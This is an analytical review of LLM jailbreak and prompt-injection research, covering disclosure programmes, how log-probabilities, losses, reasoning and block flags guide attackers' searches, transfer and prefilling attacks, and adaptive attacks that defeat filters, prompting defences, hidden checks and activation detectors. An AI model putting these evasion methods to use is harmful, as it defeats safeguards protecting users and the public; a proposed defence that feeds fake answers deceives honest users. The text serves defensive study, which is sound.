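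Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that the system for reporting jailbreaks still works badly. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. A researcher who wants to report one that concerns weapons of mass destruction has to be admitted to a bounty programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's own grading. The agreements leave it unclear whether the researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

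Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then known, about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for the whole industry that would grade each report, notify all the affected companies at once and let the researcher publish after a limited embargo. A centre called CERT/CC has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws in much the same way since 1988.

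### Retraining on a few examples

A report of an attack is much more useful if it helps the developer block a whole kind of attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could learn from one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other prohibited requests. They then fine-tuned an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that the system's overall refusal rate stayed the same.

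Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. One alteration replaced the codes in the training examples with Morse code. The researchers also tried filters that match patterns of characters. These worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the altered ones.

With these reductions, an attack that had worked half the time would work 0.2% of the time, and an altered version of it would work 3.2% of the time. If each try were independent, someone who kept sending altered versions would have an even chance of succeeding within about 22 tries. Retraining therefore works better if the developer also closes accounts that keep triggering flags.

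The experiment used models from 2024, and the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so it does not show how well the classifier would resist someone searching for its new weaknesses. They also assumed the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the response had reached the user, for example through slower checks or human review. A jailbreak that nobody notices or reports provides no example to learn from.

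Published response times are much longer than the experiment might suggest. Anthropic had a new classifier for the technique in the Amazon report by 30 June 2026, 18 days after the government's order. Nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime, but a service that stayed online would have been exposed. Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite the rules for the biology classifier, although that work was meant to reduce false positives. For jailbreaks at the top of its severity scale, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearing house to publish the time to fix for each model, which would show whether companies keep such promises.

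### Models with public weights

None of this helps with a model whose weights are public. The developer cannot see what people ask, close their accounts or update the copies they have downloaded. Refusal training adds little protection, because users can remove it with further training.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, since a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. In October 2026, AISI reported that a test of this method on open-weight models that work with proteins found it effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone with suitable data may therefore be able to restore the missing ability. Protein models are specialised, so the result may not carry over to chat models.

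Guardrails on closed models lose some of their value if an open model can soon do the same things. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If open models keep following this closely, even perfect guardrails on a closed model would delay attackers by only a few months. Defenders could still use the stronger model during that time to find and fix flaws.

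Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging an open model by how much risk it adds beyond what existing tools allow. In 2024, they and their colleagues considered the added risk low for finding software flaws but substantial for creating intimate images of people without their consent. Their judgement about software flaws needs revisiting, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and open models may come to do the same.

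Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote it. But these defences move much of the burden from developers to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, noting that people can no longer take realistic pictures and videos as a sign that something is authentic.

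### Where the three views part

Four questions divide those who think perfect enforcement is unrealistic, those who think guardrails can be strong enough, and those who look for protection outside the model. How much do a model's outputs reveal to someone searching for a jailbreak, and can developers withhold that information? Do defences survive attackers who adapt to them? Some researchers have offered mathematical proofs that perfect filtering is impossible, but do these apply to the systems companies deploy? And is a jailbreak worth the effort and expense to an attacker, given what they could get elsewhere?

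## How much model outputs reveal to an attacker, and whether it can be withheld

To search for an adversarial token sequence, an attacker needs to know whether one attempt came closer to success than another. On a closed service, the attacker has to judge this from what the service sends back. If all failed attempts looked the same, the attacker could only guess.

Suppose an attacker who wants the prohibited lemon cake recipe tries four suffixes. The numbers are invented.

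| Suffix | Probability that the response begins with "Sure" | Log-probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | −9.2 | "I can't help with that." |
| B | 0.00005 | −9.9 | "I can't help with that." |
| C | 0.0004 | −7.8 | "I can't help with that." |
| D, a variation on C | 0.0016 | −6.4 | "I can't help with that." |

An attacker who sees the log-probabilities drops B, keeps C and builds D from it. Four more improvements of the same size would raise the probability to 41%. If the attacker sees only the responses, all four are identical refusals and give no reason to prefer any of the suffixes. A succeeds about once in 10,000 tries and C about once in 2,500, so telling them apart by sending each one repeatedly would take tens of thousands of queries.

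### Counting the leak in bits

Information theory measures in bits how much an attacker learns from each response. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and it halves the number of candidates. If one suffix in a trillion works, finding one takes about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. An attacker who learns nothing from failures needs about a trillion guesses. If a guardrail blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts and reveals only whether each was blocked, the attacker can nearly always predict the result, so each result carries about 0.011 bits on average. Getting 40 bits then takes at least 3,500 queries. Nobody knows how to run a search efficient enough to reach that minimum, but even a weak signal could greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

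Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this reasoning to language models. They write Z for what the attacker observes after a query and T for what the attacker wants to learn, such as whether the attack succeeds. The leak per query is the mutual information I(Z;T), the average of

log₂ [ p(z, t) / (p(z) · p(t)) ]

This is zero if the observation has nothing to do with success. If ε is the probability of failure that the attacker will accept, their formula for the number of queries N is

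N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For ε = 1%, the numerator is 6.6 bits. An attacker then needs about 660 queries if each leaks 0.01 bits, or about 66 if each leaks 0.1 bits.

The formula is not a strict minimum, although the paper presents it as one. If T is a single yes-or-no fact and one response reveals it completely, the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives seven. The formula also describes someone learning a fixed fact, whereas a jailbreaker has to find an input that works.

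The experiments give better support for the general pattern. Kaneko and Baldwin ran three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, on seven models and estimated the leak in each case. When attacks used the responses to plan their next attempt, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only rephrased the request, without using the responses, did not follow this pattern. On average, an attacker needed about a thousand queries with the response text alone, about a hundred with log-probabilities as well, and a few dozen with the model's visible reasoning.

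The ratios between these numbers are more informative than the numbers themselves. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the response as harmful, which is a much looser test than requiring a detailed answer to a question about weapons. Each attack was also limited to 2,000 queries, and several of the models were small.

### Log-probabilities

Developers who use a model through an API can often request more than the text of its response. In December 2023, OpenAI began to show them the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used log-probabilities to guide a random search for suffixes that made the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. They tested 50 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the responses,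 counting only the highest grade as a success.

Scores are most useful to an attacker who already has a promising prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo, a hand-written prompt alone worked on 28% of the requests, and the score-guided search raised this to 96%. With GPT-4o, the search raised the success rate from 72% to 100%, starting from a prompt that the researchers had rewritten by hand for that model. Their original prompt had a success rate of 0% on GPT-4o, and searching from there barely helped.

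In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried the harder task of making a version of GPT-3.5 write exact harmful strings. They used an open model to shortlist changes to the prompt and the target's log-probabilities to choose among them. They succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings when spending at most 10 cents per string, and on 86% when spending up to 20 cents. The starting prompt mattered here too. It produced 28% of the strings without any search, and when the researchers started from random tokens, they succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings.

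Two of their attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, show how much the target's scores help. Both used the larger Vicuna-13B as the substitute. The attack that found suffixes using only the substitute never produced the exact string, while the one that also used the target's scores succeeded 38.8% of the time.

Safety classifiers can leak scores as well. In early 2024, OpenAI's moderation service returned a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content, along with a yes or no. Hayase and colleagues searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of these numbers. After 2,000 free requests, each carrying 32 strings, they had one suffix that kept the service from flagging 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings. About a third of the strings in the collection had passed without a suffix, so the classifier was not strict to begin with.

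### Recovering part of a model

Scores can also reveal lasting facts about the model that produced them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two commercial models from their APIs. In that layer, the model turns a list of h internal numbers into one score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(x)

Here g(x) is the internal list of h numbers for the input x, W is a table of weights, and z is the list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens while h is only 2,048, so the scores can't all vary independently. If h were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and a third query would add nothing new. An attacker who collects enough of these lists can find h by counting how many are independent. The same lists also determine W, except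 for a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the full table for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage, two small older models, for less than $20. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. OpenAI had approved the experiments and confirmed the sizes.

The researchers recovered only one of the model's many layers and saw no obvious way to reach the others. This did not jailbreak the model or give them the gradients that an algorithm like GCG needs. The attack combined two features that look harmless on their own, log-probabilities and logit bias (a setting that lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely). Having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

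OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for text in the user's own prompt around September 2023, according to Hayase and colleagues. In March 2024, it stopped logit bias from affecting which tokens' log-probabilities users could see. This made Hayase and colleagues' method obsolete, but in May 2024 they could still have inferred the scores at greater expense.

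Carlini and colleagues measured how many more queries such inference takes. With log-probabilities, one query revealed four tokens' scores, or a quarter of a query per score. Without log-probabilities, but with logit bias, their best method still recovered the scores but needed 3.7 queries for each, about 15 times as many.

### Losses from fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own examples without seeing its weights. During training, the service reports the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the output the customer wants. GCG minimises a similar loss, so an attacker can use the reported values to score candidate token sequences even if the chat interface provides no scores.

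Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, did this with Google's Gemini models. Google did not document how its service calculated the loss, and the service returned the losses in shuffled order, but the researchers still extracted a usable, if noisy, signal. Their attacks succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a standard set of prompt injection tests, depending on the model. They did not test jailbreaks, but the signal is not specific to prompt injection, since it measures how likely the model is to produce any output the attacker chooses.

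The researchers reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. This also took some control away from honest developers, who use the same settings to train their models well. Screening out malicious customers would have been difficult because the researchers' training jobs looked like ordinary ones to Google.

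### Visible reasoning

A log-probability shows an attacker that one attempt was better than another, but not why. Visible reasoning can show why. If the attacker asks for a yellow dessert and the model writes that yellow probably means lemon before it refuses, the attacker learns which word to replace. This may be why Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks needed fewer queries with reasoning than with log-probabilities.

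For at least four of the seven models tested, the "reasoning" was just the steps the model wrote out when asked to think step by step. A developer can hide a reasoning model's separate notes or show only a summary, but to withhold this kind of reasoning from attackers, they would also have to stop the model from explaining itself in its answers. Honest users need those explanations to check a calculation or find where an argument went wrong.

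Attacks on reasoning models have widely varying success rates. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) compares several, including H-CoT and AutoRAN, two earlier attacks on the reasoning that models use to decide whether a request is safe. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, H-CoT succeeded 60% of the time and AutoRAN 69%. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the rates were 11% and 5%. The paper's own attack reached 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet, so the lower rates don't show that the model was robust. The comparison doesn't isolate how much seeing a model's reasoning contributed to each attack's success.

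### The wording of refusals

Even a short refusal can reveal the rule behind it, as in "I can't give recipes for citrus desserts" rather than "I can't help with that." Many automated attacks use a second language model to read each response and write an improved attempt. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that ordinary refusals help these programs learn from failed attempts.

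One countermeasure is to give the attacker false information. When the model refuses, another model writes a harmless response that looks like a successful jailbreak, such as a confident introduction followed by meaningless text in code. A third model checks that the fake is convincing. The attacking program then counts the fake as a success and stops.

The researchers tested this with four attack programs, six models and four sets of prohibited requests. In the best cases, the attack success rate fell from 94% to zero. Averaged over all the attacks, it fell by 61 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and by 11 points for GPT-5 mini, which had already resisted most of the attacks. The fakes were less effective against X-Teaming, an attack that builds up over a conversation. On one set of requests, its success rate against GPT-5 mini fell from 54% to 29%.

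The researchers ran the attack programs with their original settings, which did not account for deception. The results therefore do not show what happens once attackers know about the fakes and check each apparent success more carefully. The experiment also does not show how much a fixed, uninformative refusal would achieve. Such a refusal hides the reason for the failure, but the program can still detect that it failed and keep trying.

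Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness for honest users, but they tested this with ordinary writing instructions. The fake answers appear only after a refusal, so the test could hardly detect their main harm, which is misleading honest users whose questions are refused by mistake. A chemistry student who asks a harmless question may believe a convincing fake answer, whereas a normal refusal would waste only a minute of her time.

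### A bare notice that a request was blocked

A service can reduce its feedback to a fixed message that it has blocked the request, but attackers can still use that information. In 2026, AISI reported universal jailbreaks of two deployed classifier systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, developed using only information about whether each attempt was flagged. The attack on Anthropic's system cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries.

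Several conditions made this easier than it would be for most attackers. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Their automated attack targeted only the classifiers, and they used a human-found jailbreak to get past the main model's refusal training. The $330 does not include the months they spent developing the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. AISI also points out that Anthropic designed its system to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets.

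Still, the result matters for the leakage argument because an attack that needs only a flag leaves almost nothing to withhold. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues left effective attacks without log-probabilities to future research. Two years later, Davies and colleagues needed only one bit per query. They used 660,000 queries, about ten times the 64,000 strings that the 2024 attack on OpenAI's moderation service submitted for scoring. The newer classifiers were probably much harder to fool, so the change from scores to flags may explain only part of the increase.

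Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures specific to this attack. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough.

### What withholding costs honest users

Hiding log-probabilities affects developers more than most chatbot users, who never see them. Developers can use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and they use logit bias to keep its output within a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. They think log-probabilities may be difficult to hide completely in the long run, because developers want them and attackers can infer them in other ways. Hiding a moderation service's scores would also stop customers from setting their own thresholds.

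A company could keep returning log-probabilities but add noise to them. OpenAI's models already did this by accident. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities for identical queries, even with the settings that should have prevented it. The noise made their search for adversarial tokens less effective, but it still succeeded most of the time.

Hayase and colleagues measured a similar effect in GPT-3.5. When they scored the same prompt 1,000 times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst prompts that their search kept usually differed by at least 3, more than 40 times as much. On the logarithmic scale used for the scores, a difference of 3 means that one output is about 20 times as likely as another. Noise large enough to hide that difference could make a token with a 40% probability appear to have a 2% probability, which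 would make the scores of little use to anyone. Smaller noise can still hide small improvements, which matter more when a search is progressing slowly.

If the noise is different each time, an attacker can also reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the results. Averaging 100 results makes the noise ten times smaller, so an attacker facing ten times as much noise needs about 100 times as many queries. That is an obstacle if the company charges for queries or monitors them, but not if the attacker can send as many as they like.

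Companies can also make the text less random. Kaneko and Baldwin found that responses leaked less when the model stuck more closely to its most likely tokens. The strongest settings they tried were outside the range that services normally use and would make answers more repetitive, a problem for someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

A service could also delay its responses. Showing text as the model writes it reveals where an output classifier stopped the response. If the service waited until the classifier had read the whole response, the user would see only that it was blocked, but everyone would wait longer for long answers. A delay also slows the search. If every answer took an extra minute and the attacker sent queries one at a time, the delay would add 458 days to a search of 660,000 queries. With 1,000 queries running at once, it would add only 11 hours, and honest users would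 still wait an extra minute for every answer.

If a service gives the same short refusal whether the classifier blocked a request or the model declined it, an attacker can't tell which one to work on, and an attack aimed only at the classifier becomes harder to guide. But a user with a harmless request can't tell what went wrong either. Anthropic switches blocked users to a weaker model, which could hide even more if the company didn't tell them, but they would then get worse answers without knowing that better ones were available.

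An attacker wants the response itself, so a company cannot hide a successful attack from someone who can recognise a correct answer. Fake responses could therefore work best against non-experts, the people Anthropic's weapons guardrails are mainly meant to stop. They would also be most dangerous to honest users in the same fields, who might follow false information about chemicals or diseases. A company would need a very low false positive rate before it could reasonably give fake responses to the people it blocks.

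### Attacks that need no output from the target

None of these restrictions prevents an attacker from searching on open models and sending only the finished suffix to the target, as in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

If a company withholds its model's log-probabilities, an attacker can use those from another company's API. Anthropic did not provide log-probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their search on GPT-4 and sent the resulting prompts to Claude. The table gives the success rates on the same 50 requests.

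| Model | Success rate of prompts found on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

Part of the success came from the hand-written prompt around the suffix. But the table shows that hiding scores gave some of Anthropic's models little protection while OpenAI was showing the scores of a model with the same weaknesses. It also shows that transfer is unpredictable, since two Claude models resisted every attempt.

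The researchers found an easier attack on those two models. Anthropic's API let developers write the beginning of Claude's response, a feature called prefilling that helps keep responses in a fixed format. An attacker could use it to supply the agreeable opening that a search would otherwise have to make likely. Combined with the hand-written prompt, this worked on all 50 requests with every Claude model in the table, although the GPT-4 grader wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's responses as successes. Hiding the model's outputs would not have prevented this attack, because it relied on what the interface let users put in.

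## Whether defences hold when the attacker adapts to them

GCG's first suffixes looked like gibberish, so a filter that rejected text no person would write could stop nearly all of them. Attackers then changed their programs to search for readable text, and the filter lost most of its effectiveness. Many published tests of guardrails end before attackers adapt, and a test that ended there would have judged this filter a success.

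### Filters for improbable text

A language model can measure how unusual a text is because it gives every token a probability. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of n tokens:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely ones.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of harmful requests, so the requests alone never triggered the filter. When they added GCG suffixes, at most 1% of the prompts got past it.

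A short adversarial suffix can pass this kind of filter when it follows a long ordinary text. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3 (a perplexity of about 20), followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 10 (a perplexity of about 22,000). The average over the whole prompt is 3.6, a perplexity of only 38. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks ten tokens at a time and would measure a perplexity of about 22,000 within the suffix.

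They then let the attacker adapt by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

L = (1 − α) · L(opening) + α · L(perplexity)

With α at 0.1, almost every attack passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger α, the suffixes became readable enough to pass but no longer worked as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten gave the best compromise. Of these shorter suffixes, 52% worked as jailbreaks and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% did both. Jain and colleagues thought the filter held up because search algorithms for text were still weak, and left open whether better ones would defeat it.

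*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes a better attack, which uses little compute to find suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 stopped GCG but missed the new suffixes. Their low perplexity gave them no advantage against filters that judge the meaning of a text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that, in Google's tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish but poorly against one that produced readable text.

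The filter also flagged harmless requests. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the simple version flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version about 9%. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so programmers would probably see more false positives than most users.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

A static test counts how many prompts from a fixed collection get past a defence. These prompts were usually chosen because they worked on earlier models, and developers often build their defences with the same or similar prompts. A filter trained on 500 known ways of asking for the lemon cake recipe will do well on those 500, but an attacker can write a new one that the filter may miss.

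A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading emails and calendar entries that contain hidden instructions. AgentDojo's standard static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have had a 0% attack success rate against the static attack.

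Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, showed that a simple defence could easily beat the standard benchmarks. Their Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites the output of an agent's tools to leave out suspicious instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 58% to zero. The researchers then attacked it in three stages on one part of the benchmark. Known attacks never succeeded. Seven new templates, which disguised the instructions as trustworthy background information, succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Ten rounds of rewriting by a language model that knew the defence raised the total to 30%.

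Attacks on PromptArmor, an earlier defence, succeeded less than 1% of the time in its published AgentDojo results, but 75.5% of the time in the same staged test. Most of those successes came from the seven templates, which were also fixed prompts. A better static test would therefore have exposed much of PromptArmor's weakness, though not most of the Sanitizer's.

Benchmarks can also make systems look too weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted their use as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%.

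Some tests that developers call adaptive are only slightly harder than static ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that a jailbreak defence withstood two kinds of adaptive attack. One added standard prompt-injection phrases to known jailbreaks. The other replaced words with synonyms to evade the component that compares new prompts with a store of old ones. The synonyms often got past that component, but the system as a whole detected more of the altered prompts than of the originals. An attacker who optimised against the whole system might have done better.

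### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 defences with attacks tailored to each. Attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences in their original evaluations, but were above 90% for most in the new tests. Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten were meant to stop prompt injection.

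All the attacks repeated four steps: propose candidate prompts, score them, select the best and use those to improve the next proposals. The researchers implemented this loop in four ways.

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG, but only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model wrote a prompt, saw the response and its score, and tried again, five times per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case, 160 attempts in all, and trained the attacking model on the results. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
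- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested eight variations at a time on earlier attempts, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. All their attacks were prompt injections.

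At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Automatic scoring produced some false successes. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but was not evidence that the defence had failed. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

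### How the defences failed

Nasr and colleagues sort the defences into four families by how they work. The table covers the seven defences they tested against prompt injection on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The query column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where 800 weren't enough.

| Defence | Family | Static attack | Adaptive search | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
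|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

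**Prompting defences** add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from text from other sources. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. A common attack on both presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, which gives even an agent focused on the user's request a reason to take that step.

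Static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. The 1% came from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, static attacks on this model succeeded 5% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. With Spotlighting, the rates were 1% and 99%, so the defence did not reduce the adaptive attack's success rate.

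RPO also works through the prompt, but it defends against jailbreaks. Its developers used gradients to find text that would make the model refuse harmful requests, testing it against existing attacks as they went. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, in one example by presenting the request as research for a spy thriller.

**Training defences** change the model's weights. Unlike ordinary refusal training, Circuit Breakers trains the model to redirect the internal activity that leads to a harmful response before it reaches the output. If this worked, the wording of the request would not matter, because any successful jailbreak has to produce the harmful content. Nasr and colleagues still reached a 100% success rate against it on HarmBench, using text inputs. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a separate test in which Schwinn and Geisler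 also reached 100% after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack altered the numbers that represent the tokens, which requires access to the weights.

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the adaptive search. StruQ, which also relies on training against prompt injection, failed in every case. Most successful attacks on these models imitated instructions from the system.

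Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early attempts to train image classifiers on a fixed set of adversarial examples. Training gave meaningful robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against similar attacks. Generating new attacks throughout training is much harder for language models. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier, while GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Generating 10,000 new GCG suffixes at 256,000 evaluations each would take about 2.6 billion evaluations.

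**Filters** are separate classifiers that check text for signs of an attack. The search program received their confidence scores as well as their decisions. Three of the four filters let through at least 90% of attacks on Gemini. PIGuard let through fewer, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without a defence. It is unclear how much of PIGuard's resistance would remain if its false positives were reduced to a practical level.

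These filters had to detect prompt injections, which is harder than detecting chemical weapons recipes. One successful injection stated that company policy required the agent to log a calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter can't recognise that instruction as harmful without knowing what the file is and what the user asked for. In a jailbreak, an output classifier can examine the prohibited response itself, so the filters' failure is only weak evidence about systems like Anthropic's.

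**Hidden checks** rely on something the attacker does not know. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run. When given the full description of MELON, the attacker wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

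Data Sentinel, the other hidden check, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them. By the end, it could pass the check and make the model do a task other than the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

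MELON still made attacks harder for people on five of six models. On a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of participants' attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average to succeed without MELON and 250 with it. Other defences had mixed results. On Grok 4, the success rate was 10.9% without Spotlighting and 2.7% with it, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 29% without Spotlighting and 44% with it. Differences between the people who attempted each version could explain some of these changes.

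*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, who attacked eight defences against prompt injection in 2025 and got past each one more than half the time.

### Detectors that look inside the model

Several studies from 2026 address jailbreaks more directly. They test detectors that examine a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt, against attackers who have the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector.

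JBShield scores each prompt for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak, and flags it only if both scores are high. Its developers tested it against a version of GCG that lowered the harmfulness score while raising the jailbreak score, and reported a 0% attack success rate. Derya and Sunar changed GCG's loss differently, to suppress the refusal direction and push the harmfulness score below its threshold. The jailbreak score stayed high, but lowering one score is enough to evade the detector. Across five settings on Llama-3-8B, their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best.

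Their replacement, RTV, measures how strongly the model's state points along the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, taking into account how much each number normally varies and how they vary together. An attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the numbers normal, but keeping them normal tends to preserve refusal. Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, and their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation.

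Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found the same weakness in four other detectors. They multiplied the share of attacks that jailbroke the model by the share the detector missed. For the detector HiddenDetect on Llama-2-7B, this gave 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78. The average across the four detectors was 0.60 on Llama-2-7B and 0.88 on Vicuna-7B.

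To check a new prompt, the researchers' own detector, MTK, ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer of the model by how close their internal states are to the new prompt's. It then records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank. A harmless prompt usually stays close to other harmless prompts at every layer. A jailbreak tends to start near the harmful ones and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, as the model comes to treat it as acceptable. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags this unusual pattern.

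Ranks change in jumps, so they have no gradient for GCG to follow. Attackers had solved the same problem in image classifiers by substituting a similar function that had gradients, so the MTK paper tested three such substitutes, each with nine different weights in the loss. After 1,000 steps, no version jailbroke Llama-2-7B undetected more than 19% of the time, and the average was 7%.

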